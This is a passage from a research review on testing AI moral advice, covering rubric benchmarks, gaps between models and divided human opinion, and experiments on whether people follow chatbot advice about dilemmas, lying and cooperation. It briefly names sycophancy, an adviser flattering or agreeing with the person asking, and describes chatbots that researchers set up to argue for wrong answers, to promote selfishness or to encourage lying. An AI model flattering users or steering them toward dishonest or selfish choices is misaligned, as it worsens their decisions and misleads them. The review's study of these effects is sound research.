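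Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one verdict over the other. For 30 problems, experts wrote the best argument they could for a randomly assigned conclusion, and other experts argued for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant. These similar averages are weaker evidence of neutrality than they seem, because the first set of conclusions was random. Rubrics that strongly favoured one side would have helped the first set in about half the problems and the second set in the other half, so the averages would have been nearly equal even if every rubric was biased. Comparing the two scores within each problem would be a better test.

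On average, 14 models from 2025 satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against each other. The first figure is probably flattering, since an empty response would also avoid giving bad advice. A bigger limitation for anyone interested in advice is that these scores are for the models' thinking traces, the reasoning a model produces before it answers, or in some cases for summaries of them. Across the models, scores for traces and for final replies correlated at only 0.21, or 0.47 after a correction for length. A model can therefore reason well in its trace and still give the user a poor reply, or the reverse.

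A companion set of 150 problems comes closer to testing the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu imagined, which applies the user's own principles. Each problem requires the model to reason within a given moral theory, and the rubric follows that theory. Models averaged about 65 percent on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning and 58 percent on Aristotle's virtue ethics, so a user with less common principles might get less competent advice.

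### Whether the low scores reflect bad reasoning

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the test's design explains much of the low scores. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything that mattered in a case, whereas the models wrote an analysis of it, and a good analysis doesn't mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 of the problems, the rubrics written by three leading models contained between 83.6 and 89.0 percent of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, by weight. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68 and 72.

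They also argue that many of the human criteria break MoReBench's own rules. Each criterion is supposed to describe something most good responses would include, but some combine several requirements or call for particular wording. GPT-5.4 judged 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria they examined to be too specific, and it proposed rewrites that another model reviewed. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

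The first result is convincing, but it shows only that the models know which considerations bear on these problems. The rewriting is harder to assess. Looser criteria make any test easier, and GPT-5.4 was one of the models whose scores went up. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may be that good at moral analysis, or the test may have become too easy to distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Chiu and colleagues already have arguments that experts deliberately wrote at low, medium and high quality, and rescoring them would help to settle this.

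Zhu and Lazar add that a score of 60 cannot be judged good or bad without scores from people doing the same task. The experts' arguments for the 30 problems offer a partial comparison, and they also scored well below full marks. Zhu and Lazar concede that graders cannot use rubrics to establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. Coverage is also a questionable goal for advice. Nadia might only need to hear "You promised him", which would score badly against a list of 23 points.

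### Reasoning and verdicts

Lazar is also a co-author of the review by Snoswell and colleagues, which is much more sceptical about what existing tests establish. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 68 tested models' verdicts and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. They want tests to emphasise reasoning over verdicts, since reasonable people can reach different verdicts. None of the papers examined whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. If those reasons did not produce the verdict, good reasons in one reply are a poor guide to what the model will say about the next case.

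The criticism from Snoswell and colleagues that matters most for advice is that, in nearly every test, whoever wrote the problem had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model. Users don't pick out these facts for the model. Nadia might ask only whether £400 is a fair price for her laptop and not mention her cousin. Only three of the papers tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. Rubric scores also come from carefully written problems, so a high score does not show that an adviser would ask Nadia whether she had promised the laptop to anyone.

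Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, object that grading reasoning against experts still relies on a human standard, so they test for incoherence instead. They put nine leading models in charge of three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a factory with a chemical leak, and reworded each situation without changing any relevant fact. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. The study tested actions, but the same method would work for advice. Like the experiment with contradictory advice about Nadia's laptop, it can reveal a mistake without an answer key.

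### Cases on which people disagree

Models agree with people best on the cases where people agree with each other. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved acceptably. Each dilemma came with about 32 judgments on average. The researchers put each one to a model as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts:

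Gap = |share of people who approve − share of model answers that approve|

When more than 90 percent of people agreed, the gap between model and human approval rates was small. When people split almost evenly, it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models. If 16 of 32 people approve, for example, a gap of that size means the model approves about 27 or about 5 times in 32. Models mostly repeated a single answer, usually "acceptable".

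The models' reasons were narrower too. Ten values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6 percent of the values models mentioned, whereas people's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and o1, are now old. Russo and colleagues also found that prompting a model with values people tend to raise on the topic shrank the gap considerably.

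Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT's ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52. An evaluator who reported only the correlation could easily miss this gap, because a model that rated every situation two points more harshly than people do would still correlate perfectly with their ratings.

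The gap matters because people probably seek advice mostly about cases that are not obvious. Russo and colleagues remark that most people already know it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler. An excellent grade on a test of clear cases can therefore be poor evidence of how well an adviser handles the questions its users bring. When opinion on a case is evenly divided, someone who hears only "that was acceptable" does not learn that half of the people who considered the question disagreed, and may go into a conversation with an angry sister expecting her to agree.

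An adviser need not copy the spread of human opinion, since Reddit commenters are not a moral authority and most users ask only once. A model that approved at random half the time would match the human split on an evenly divided case, but each user would in effect get a coin toss. It would also fail one of Libert and colleagues' tests, in which near-random verdicts count as a fault. A better reply would say that people disagree, explain why, and perhaps still recommend something. Evaluators could credit such a reply by using a rubric to grade what it says about the disagreement, which a count of verdicts would miss.

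### What a high grade licenses

A high grade shows something about the text, such as that readers found it as useful as Appiah's or that it covered most of the points on a philosopher's list. This is enough to reject an adviser that recommends lying to a cousin, or to choose which of two advisers to test in an expensive trial. It is not evidence about anyone's decision, because people may rate advice highly without acting on it. Terwiesch and Meincke say they do not know whether people would have followed the advice, and in one experiment with real donations, advice that people rated highly did not change what they did.

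Advice can earn a high grade without improving anyone's decision, or improve decisions despite a low grade. Suppose 100 people who have been overpaid by a friend consult an adviser, and every reply scores 95 out of 100. If they had all already decided to return the money, the advice improved no decisions. A second adviser replies only "It isn't your money" and scores 20, but leads 10 people who would have kept the money to return it. By any standard on which they ought to return it, the second adviser did more good.

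## Testing whether people follow advice and whether they can tell good from bad

The next step after grading the advice is to test whether people follow it. Many experiments show that people do, at least in the judgments they report. Far fewer test whether people follow good advice more often than bad, and most of those use questions with known answers.

### Advice for and against the same option

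Researchers usually measure influence by randomly giving some people advice for an option and others advice against it, then asking everyone for a judgment. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the advice.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, ran an experiment of this kind three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They first asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side. Each participant read one of these answers alongside the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley dilemma, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The experiment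 had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three wordings.

The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the answers of 767. The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority in the footbridge case. In that case, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 63 percent approved of pushing the man after reading advice from ChatGPT to push, compared with 25 percent after reading its advice not to. For advice from the "moral advisor", the figures were 72 and 17 percent.

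The gap between opposite pieces of advice was 55 percentage points for the moral adviser and 38 for ChatGPT, although the 2023 paper describes the two sources as having almost the same effect. The difference between these gaps had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. The data are therefore compatible with people giving considerably less weight to advice from a chatbot. They do show that the chatbot keeps most of its influence when people are told about it.

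Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the advice influenced them, but this figure alone doesn't show that. People who can be swayed would still have chosen one side without advice, so only advice for the other side changes their answer. The 38-point gap between the two groups therefore means that advice changed at least 19 percent of answers, averaged over both groups. If it changed no more than that, about 80 percent of participants would have given the same answer without advice, in line with what they reported.

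Better evidence comes from how participants thought they would have judged without advice. Their answers still differed according to which advice they had read, in both dilemmas and for both sources. If people could recognise the influence and allow for it, the two groups would have given about the same answers. Participants were also less confident about others, with only 67 percent thinking that the others would have judged the same without advice.

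### Who was left out, and what was missing

The analysis left out 59 percent of the people recruited. After the experiment, participants had to identify who had advised them and which side the advice had taken, and the researchers dropped everyone who got either question wrong. Because this test came after the advice, the people who passed may have differed between the groups, which could bias the comparison.

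An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose the advice has no effect, so 40 in 100 people approve of pushing whichever advice they read. Suppose also that people remember advice better when they agree with it, so 60 percent of those who agree pass the test and 30 percent of those who disagree do. Among 100 people advised to push, 24 who approve and 18 who disapprove pass, so 57 percent of those who pass approve. Among 100 people advised not to push, 12 who approve and 36 who disapprove pass, so 25 percent of those who pass approve. Researchers who compared only the people who passed would find a 32-point effect, although the true effect is zero.

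There is no evidence that this happened, and later experiments with far fewer exclusions also found that advice shifts judgments. The influence is probably real, but its size in this experiment is uncertain. Researchers can avoid the problem by checking attention before they show the advice, or by analysing all participants in their assigned groups.

The experiment also had no unaided group, so it couldn't show how far either piece of advice moved people from the judgment they would otherwise have made. If 30 percent of people would have approved of pushing without advice, then ChatGPT's advice to push moved 33 people in 100 toward approval and its advice not to push moved 5 away from it. If 45 percent would have approved, the numbers are 18 and 20. The argument that contradictory advice must mislead someone depends on the smaller number in each pair, so it could establish substantial harm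 or hardly any. Krügel and colleagues write that ChatGPT "threatens to corrupt" users' judgment, but their experiment could show only that its advice made a large difference.

### Taking the reasons away

ChatGPT may influence people because it argues well. Krügel and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up experiment that used only the footbridge dilemma. They took one answer for the sacrifice and one against, and showed some people the whole text and others only the recommendation. The analysis covered 1,269 people who had passed the same sort of test as before.

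| Source and form of the advice | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The arguments had no detectable effect. For ChatGPT the gap was wider without them, though this could easily be chance. The arguments didn't help the moral adviser either, so the result is not peculiar to chatbots. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma accept any advice because it spares them the burden of choosing. The published version, *Justification optional*, presents this only as a possibility, which seems right, since the experiment did not measure whether anyone felt relieved.

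The researchers also suspect that people follow the advice first and find it plausible afterwards. Among participants who followed advice with an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, while those who thought it came from a moral adviser rated it 3.79, although the wording was the same. The researchers reason that people who followed a source with little authority had to justify doing so, and therefore convinced themselves that the text was plausible. They had assigned the sources at random, so they reject the reverse explanation, that people followed ChatGPT because they found the text plausible.

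But participants chose whether to follow the advice, rather than being assigned at random. If ChatGPT has less authority, the people who follow it may be more likely to have liked the argument. Across all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the ratings were much closer, at 3.95 and 3.76, as one would expect if much of the gap came from who chose to follow.

### Distrusted advisers still influence people

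In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people say they trust AI less than humans on moral questions. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with a human adviser. This distrust might suggest that they are fairly safe from bad advice.

Trusting AI moral advice and following it don't seem to be the same thing. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, and moved them more when that advice was deontological. Asking people whether they trust AI on ethics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how its advice changes their judgments.

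*What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation by Wolff (2026), compared AI and human advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in influence. The first study used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Deontological advice made people more likely to refuse the sacrifice, but utilitarian advice had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the footbridge results of Krügel and colleagues. If only the advice against pushing had influenced people in those experiments, most people would have had to favour pushing when given no advice, but earlier research found that most people reject it. The two sets of experiments used different dilemmas and wordings, which may explain the conflict.

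In Wolff's second study, which used 20 everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic advice shifted people's decisions. In the third study, participants received advice from an AI and a human at once. When the two disagreed, participants went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it. In the fourth, participants decided before they saw any advice, and they were much less likely to stick to their decision if the advice opposed it. This is some evidence against the idea that advice mainly relieves people of having to choose, since these participants had already chosen.

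Wolff interprets the findings as showing that people use advice as a heuristic, a mental shortcut that saves effort. But the third study fits at least as well with people weighing what they read. Someone who ignores the source and follows the advice that seems more helpful may have thought about it carefully, or may call it helpful only because they took it.

### Everyday dilemmas and a useless adviser

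Landes and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in three studies, using ordinary conflicts between a person's own interests and someone else's. In one conflict, which resembles Nadia's case, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point slider, from −50 for the egoistic option to 50 for the altruistic one.

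In the first study, 189 UK adults judged six dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each, all of it either egoistic or altruistic. GPT-4o wrote the advice, but half of the design attributed it to Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. The advice shifted judgments by about 13 points under one name and 15 under the other. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but that had no detectable effect on how far their judgments shifted. Landes and colleagues call the two equally persuasive, but their data are too imprecise to show this. The 95 percent confidence interval for the two-point difference extends about 11 points either way, which is nearly as large as the whole effect.

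The second study made the adviser visibly good or bad. Its 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed it to give useful advice to some participants and advice that only looked useful to others. When one participant in the second group asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version 38.0 and the useless one −33.4. They then judged their original dilemma again with a passage of advice from the first study, presented as something AdviceAI had just written.

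The useless adviser was at least as persuasive as the useful one. Judgments after egoistic and altruistic advice differed by about 24 points when AdviceAI had been useful and 29 points when it had been useless, but these two gaps were not significantly different. The 95 percent interval implies that a good record widened the gap by no more than about 5 points. Participants nevertheless said they would be more willing to follow the useful adviser.

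Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these results. The researchers chose these dilemmas because advice had worked on them in the first study, so the shifts are probably larger than they would be for a typical dilemma. Also, AdviceAI's bad record consisted of nonsense about other problems, while its final advice was sensible. A person who judged that advice on its merits would have been right to ignore the earlier nonsense.

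Egoistic advice changed people's answers by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 14.8 for altruistic advice. These averages count movement in either direction, including some unrelated to the advice, since few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. In the published model, the net movement towards the advice was about 18 points after egoistic advice, and 6 or 11 points after altruistic advice, depending on whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless.

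In the third study, 663 people used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read its advice to take the selfish option. One group got the good reasons used in the earlier studies. Another got a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text as long as the others. The last group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The bare recommendation moved people 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons left people 7 points more altruistic than before.

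### Whether people were deferring

Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to AdviceAI, though not blindly. If people had changed their minds because they appreciated the reasons, good reasons should have moved them more than a bare recommendation did. The study found no such difference, so the researchers infer that people checked whether the advice seemed good enough and, if it did, adopted it because AdviceAI had recommended it.

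That inference relies heavily on a difference that the study was too small to measure well. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a 95 percent interval of −1 to 7 points for the difference, so the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The follow-up by Krügel and colleagues makes it more likely that they added nothing, but it used a very different dilemma.

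The bare recommendation also hinted at a reason. It told people to sell the laptop for more money and reminded them that the internet price was $300, so any reader could work out that the main reason to break the promise was the extra $100. People who changed their answers might have been reconsidering the case for themselves after reading the recommendation, rather than deferring to it.

A control group that answered the same question twice without any advice would have helped, because people might shift a little on a second try anyway. If people drift 7 points towards altruism without advice, then the absurd reasons had no effect and the bare recommendation moved people by 14 points, twice as much as it seemed to. Landes and colleagues had not predicted the apparent backfire and are suitably cautious about it.

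The second study is also hard to explain by deference, because someone who defers to an adviser would normally care whether it talks nonsense. Landes and colleagues accept that their results rule out deference based on an adviser's reputation, and propose that people defer to one piece of advice at a time. They may be right, but the advice may also have simply drawn attention to an option. Researchers could compare the two explanations by showing some people "I recommend selling for $300" from an adviser, and others an unattributed "One option is to sell for $300". If both groups' answers shifted equally, the adviser's endorsement would have added nothing.

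The evidence that people follow AI moral advice is much stronger than the evidence about why they do. The reason matters if deference is a loss in itself, as some philosophers argue. But knowing when people follow the advice is more important for finding out whether their decisions get better.

### When following advice helps

Take a set of questions with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the share that people get right unaided, and q the share that the adviser gets right. Advice can help only when the person is wrong and the adviser is right. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of the person's, this happens on a fraction q(1 − p) of questions. Call f₁ the share of these on which the person switches to the right answer. Advice can do harm only when the person is right and the adviser is wrong, which happens on a fraction (1 − q)p. Call f₂ the share of these on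 which the person switches to the wrong answer. The change in accuracy is then

Change = q(1 − p)f₁ − (1 − q)p f₂

Suppose that people are right 70 percent of the time and switch half the time when an adviser disagrees with them, whether or not the adviser is right. With an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time, the gain is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12 and the loss is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07, so accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent. With an adviser that is right 60 percent of the time, the gain is 0.09 and the loss is 0.14, so accuracy falls to 65 percent, even though the adviser is still right more often than not and people are just as willing to follow it.

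When the two switching rates are equal, the formula reduces to f(q − p). People who can't tell good advice from bad will therefore benefit only from an adviser that is more accurate than they are. People who can tell the difference may benefit from a worse one. The condition is

f₁ / f₂ > p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)

If the user is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and the adviser 60% of the time (q = 0.6), the right-hand side is about 1.56. The adviser is right less often than the user, but it will still help if the user is more than 1.56 times as likely to switch towards right advice as towards wrong advice.

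The independence assumption often fails, because a question that is hard for people may also be hard for an adviser. Overlapping mistakes don't change the result when the switching rates are equal, but they matter a great deal for selective users. Suppose again that p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, and that people switch towards right advice 60 percent of the time and towards wrong advice 30 percent of the time. If mistakes are independent, accuracy rises by about 2 points. But if the adviser is wrong on every question the person gets wrong, it never corrects them and still misleads them on some of the other questions, so accuracy falls by 3 points. Sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking, would produce this kind of overlap.

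The formula also helps to interpret the larger shift after egoistic advice. If the altruistic option is right in both of the dilemmas that Landes and colleagues used, then the egoistic advice did more harm than the altruistic advice did good. This may be simply because most people started out on the right side, rather than because people take bad advice more readily. In the third study, which used the same dilemmas, people started at about 25 on a scale from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic), so they had 75 points of room to become more egoistic and only 25 to become more altruistic. As a crude measure, egoistic advice moved them about a quarter of the way to the egoistic end of the scale, while altruistic advice moved them between a quarter and a half of the way to the altruistic end.

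### Experiments where the answers are known

Nobody can fill in p and q for most moral questions without first taking a side. Puzzles with correct answers allow a cleaner test. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School on what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their questions had tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

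In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 answered them with the option of consulting a chatbot. For each question, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give the right answer or to argue confidently for the tempting wrong one. People working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was not. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

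When people opened the chat, they followed right answers 92.7 percent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. These are not switching rates, because the wrong answers were tempting ones that many people would have given anyway, and reading them as switching rates can make people look almost completely undiscriminating. The changes in accuracy are more informative. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points out of a possible 54.2, which makes f₁ about 0.46. Wrong advice lowered it by 14.3 points out of a possible 45.8, which makes f₂ about 0.31. Both rates include the many questions on which people had access to the chatbot but didn't use it.

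So people were somewhat selective, which means that a chatbot that was right half the time would have raised average accuracy from 45.8 to about 51 percent. By the formula, it would have needed to be right on only 36 percent of questions to do no net harm. This threshold is low partly because the questions were designed to catch people out. If people were right 70 percent of the time unaided and switched answers at the same rates, the chatbot would have to be right on 61 percent of questions to break even. Advice therefore has to be right more often on easy moral questions than on hard ones, because people start with more correct answers that bad advice could change.

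The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make them more careful. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. Those who opened the chat rejected its wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender. But the people given money and feedback also got 64.2 percent of questions right when answering alone, compared with 42.4 percent for the others. Once the formula accounts for this, the switching rates barely differ. f₁ is 0.47 with money and feedback and 0.45 without, and f₂ is 0.29 with them and 0.28 without. Each person answered only one question alone, so these estimates are imprecise. They suggest that people rejected more wrong advice because they could work out more of the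 answers themselves, and not necessarily because they had become better judges of advice.

Feedback seems to help people learn which adviser to rely on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some got an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer. When people found out the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent. When they did not find out, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 percent, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. The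 truth was easier to argue for only when people were already very confident of their own answer.

People who follow moral advice rarely get feedback of this kind, so they must judge the advice mainly by its text. Of the moral experiments, the third study by Landes and colleagues comes closest to testing whether they can, but it varied only the reasons and kept the recommendation the same. Its participants could recognise a silly argument about sentient laptops, but they might still follow a bad recommendation that came with sensible-sounding reasons, which a modern chatbot can supply for almost anything.

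Researchers could estimate both switching rates using moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, if they include an unaided group and make the advice equally well written on both sides. Suppose that 70 people in 100 say unaided that they would return a friend's overpayment. After advice to return it, 80 say so, and after advice to keep it, 63 do. Then f₁ is 10/30, or 0.33, and f₂ is 7/70, or 0.10. People would be more than three times as likely to switch towards good advice as towards bad. An adviser that was right in 42 percent of such cases would therefore still improve slightly more decisions than it worsened.

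## Measuring choices with real money at stake

Most of the moral experiments described so far recorded what people said about imaginary cases. Someone who says they would honour the laptop deal with their uncle gives up nothing and may enjoy sounding honest, but they might hesitate if the extra $100 were real.

Researchers can make people less likely to answer just to look good by using incentivised choices, which have real consequences, usually money for the participant or someone else. Participants may still want to look good, but doing so now costs them money. Researchers still have to assume which choice in each game is better.

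### A die that nobody else sees

Lies are hard to count when only the liar knows the truth, as when a self-employed shopkeeper reports her own income to the tax authorities, an example from the website of *Preferences for Truth-telling*. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) measured dishonesty in a group without identifying individual liars. Each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for a higher number. Nobody else can check any single report. But a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time, so a large group of honest people would report about 3.5 on average, and about 16.7 percent of them would report a six. If the group's reports are clearly higher than that, some of its members lied.

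Suppose that anyone who lies reports a six. Let x be the share of people who lie when they roll something lower, and s the share who report a six. Then

s = 1/6 + (5/6)x, so x = (6s − 1)/5

If 300 people in 600 report a six, then s is 0.5 and x is 0.4. About 100 of them really rolled a six and the other 200 or so lied, but the researcher cannot tell who lied. Some liars turn a two into a four instead of claiming a six, so researchers usually compare average reports as well.

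The standard here is that people should report truthfully even when lying would earn them money and nobody could find out. Few people would dispute this, although a strict consequentialist might see little harm in moving a pound from a research budget to a participant.

### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, used the die roll to test AI advice. They had 367 people write advice for future players, encouraging either honesty or dishonesty. They then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model tiny by current standards, to produce more advice of each kind. After discarding incoherent and unclear texts, they kept 20 of each kind from the human writers and 20 of each kind from GPT-J.

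Another 1,817 people rolled the die. They could earn 50p for reporting a one, £1 for a two and so on up to £3 for a six, though the researchers paid only a random tenth of them. One group received no advice. The other eight groups covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, an AI or human author, and knowing or not knowing which had written it. The table shows the results for people who did not know whether an AI or a human had written their advice.

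| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honesty, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honesty, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonesty, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonesty, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

People lied a little without encouragement. AI advice to lie raised the average report by 0.61 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.32 to 0.89). By the formula above, the share of people who would lie to claim a six rose from about 5 to 19 percent.

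Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no detectable difference. They reported 4.61 on average, compared with 4.59 for people who were not told. The interval for this difference runs from −0.24 to 0.29, so disclosure might have removed up to two fifths of the effect, but not most of it. People who were not told the source could not work it out, guessing correctly 401 times out of 803.

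They also conclude that advice to be honest does not work, which is harder to establish. An honest group would average 3.5, so honesty advice could lower the unaided average of 3.98 by only 0.48, whereas dishonest advice could raise it by 2.02. The AI's dishonest advice moved people about 30 percent of the way to the maximum. Equally effective honesty advice would have lowered the average by about 0.14, which the experiment was too small to detect. The interval for the effect of AI honesty advice runs from −0.28 to 0.31, so the advice might have removed more than half of the over-reporting.

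The experiment shows how people respond when an AI encourages them to lie, but not how often AI advisers do this, since GPT-J did so only because the researchers had trained it to. The stakes were also low. Reporting a one as a six was worth an extra £2.50 to those who were paid, or 25p on average across all participants. Still, Leib and colleagues cite research in which people who lied in the task were also more likely to ride public transport without paying and to miss work without a reason.

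### Games about generosity and trust

*Chatbot or Humanaut* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) tested human and AI advice in three classic games. Its 2024 appendix gives the rules, with each token worth one US cent. In the stag hunt, two players each choose between a safe option that always pays 50 tokens and a risky one that pays 100 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. In the public goods game, each player has 100 tokens and can put any number into a fund, which grows by half before the two players share it equally. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 tokens and the other has to accept the result.

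Babin and Chauhan found that both kinds of advice made people more prosocial, and that human advice had the larger effect. They report gains of 14 percent in the probability of the cooperative choice in the stag hunt, 19 percent in contributions to the fund and 8 percent in the dictator game. Players also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it. In at least one version of the experiment, players chose which source to hear from. If generous people tend to choose human advice, comparing those players would make human advice look more effective than it is.

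The word "prosocial" fits some of the three games better than others. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a token gets three quarters of it back and gives the other player three quarters as well, so the contributor loses a quarter of a token while the pair gains half a token. In the dictator game, the total is fixed, so whether giving is better depends on one's view of fairness. The stag hunt is barely a moral test. The risky option pays more on average only if the other player is more likely than not to choose it, so a person who plays safe may just doubt that a stranger will cooperate.

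Beliefs about the other player also complicate the results of *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024). Its 500 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people earn 5 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other earns 1. Four fifths of the participants could first chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two choices. The chatbot influenced people's choices even when they knew about its bias. But these people also knew that their partner's chatbot had the same bias. Those whose chatbot promoted defection therefore had good reason to expect their partner to defect, and might have defected because of that, even if they didn't trust the chatbot at all.

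In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), Møller, Galdeman and colleagues had 1,283 people play a flood-prevention game in small groups. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute. If the group contributed at least 6 per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone lost them. In some groups, players chatted each round with an AI instructed to promote either cooperation or selfishness. In the personalised versions, the AI adapted its arguments to how each player liked to divide money.

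| AI's instructions | Rounds in which groups met the target | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.75 of 5 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Cooperation | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperation, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfishness, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The selfish advice made groups fail more often and left the average player with less money, so it did harm whether we judge it by the group's success or by players' earnings.

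The cooperative advice had an effect mainly in the first round, while the selfish advice had an effect throughout. Møller and colleagues are concerned that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. But the selfish AI also recommended larger changes, typically cutting contributions by two or three tokens, whereas the cooperative AI recommended adding about one. And because unaided groups contributed only slightly more than the target, a small drop was enough to make many groups miss it.

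### Selfish advice as an excuse

Selfish advice may appeal to people partly because it gives them someone to blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, tested whether other people accept this excuse. Sixty people chose either to keep £4 or to keep £2.40 and give £1.60 to a carbon-offset programme. Some had read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Then 633 US adults learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received and could fine them. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on a fine, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

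Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on fining selfish people who had received no advice. They spent about a fifth less, 4.34 points, on those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 points on those who had ignored advice to be generous. Selfish advice reduced the fines about equally whether it came from an AI (4.33 points) or a person (4.35 points).

Evaluators rated selfish people as more responsible when the advice had come from an AI rather than a person, but did not fine them more. Researchers relying only on the ratings would have concluded that the source of the advice affects how people treat those who follow it.

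The fines also give some support to the assumption that the generous choice was better, since people spent much more of their own money fining selfish people than generous ones. But they still spent an average of 1.96 points fining generous people, so not everyone agreed.

### Talking over a donation

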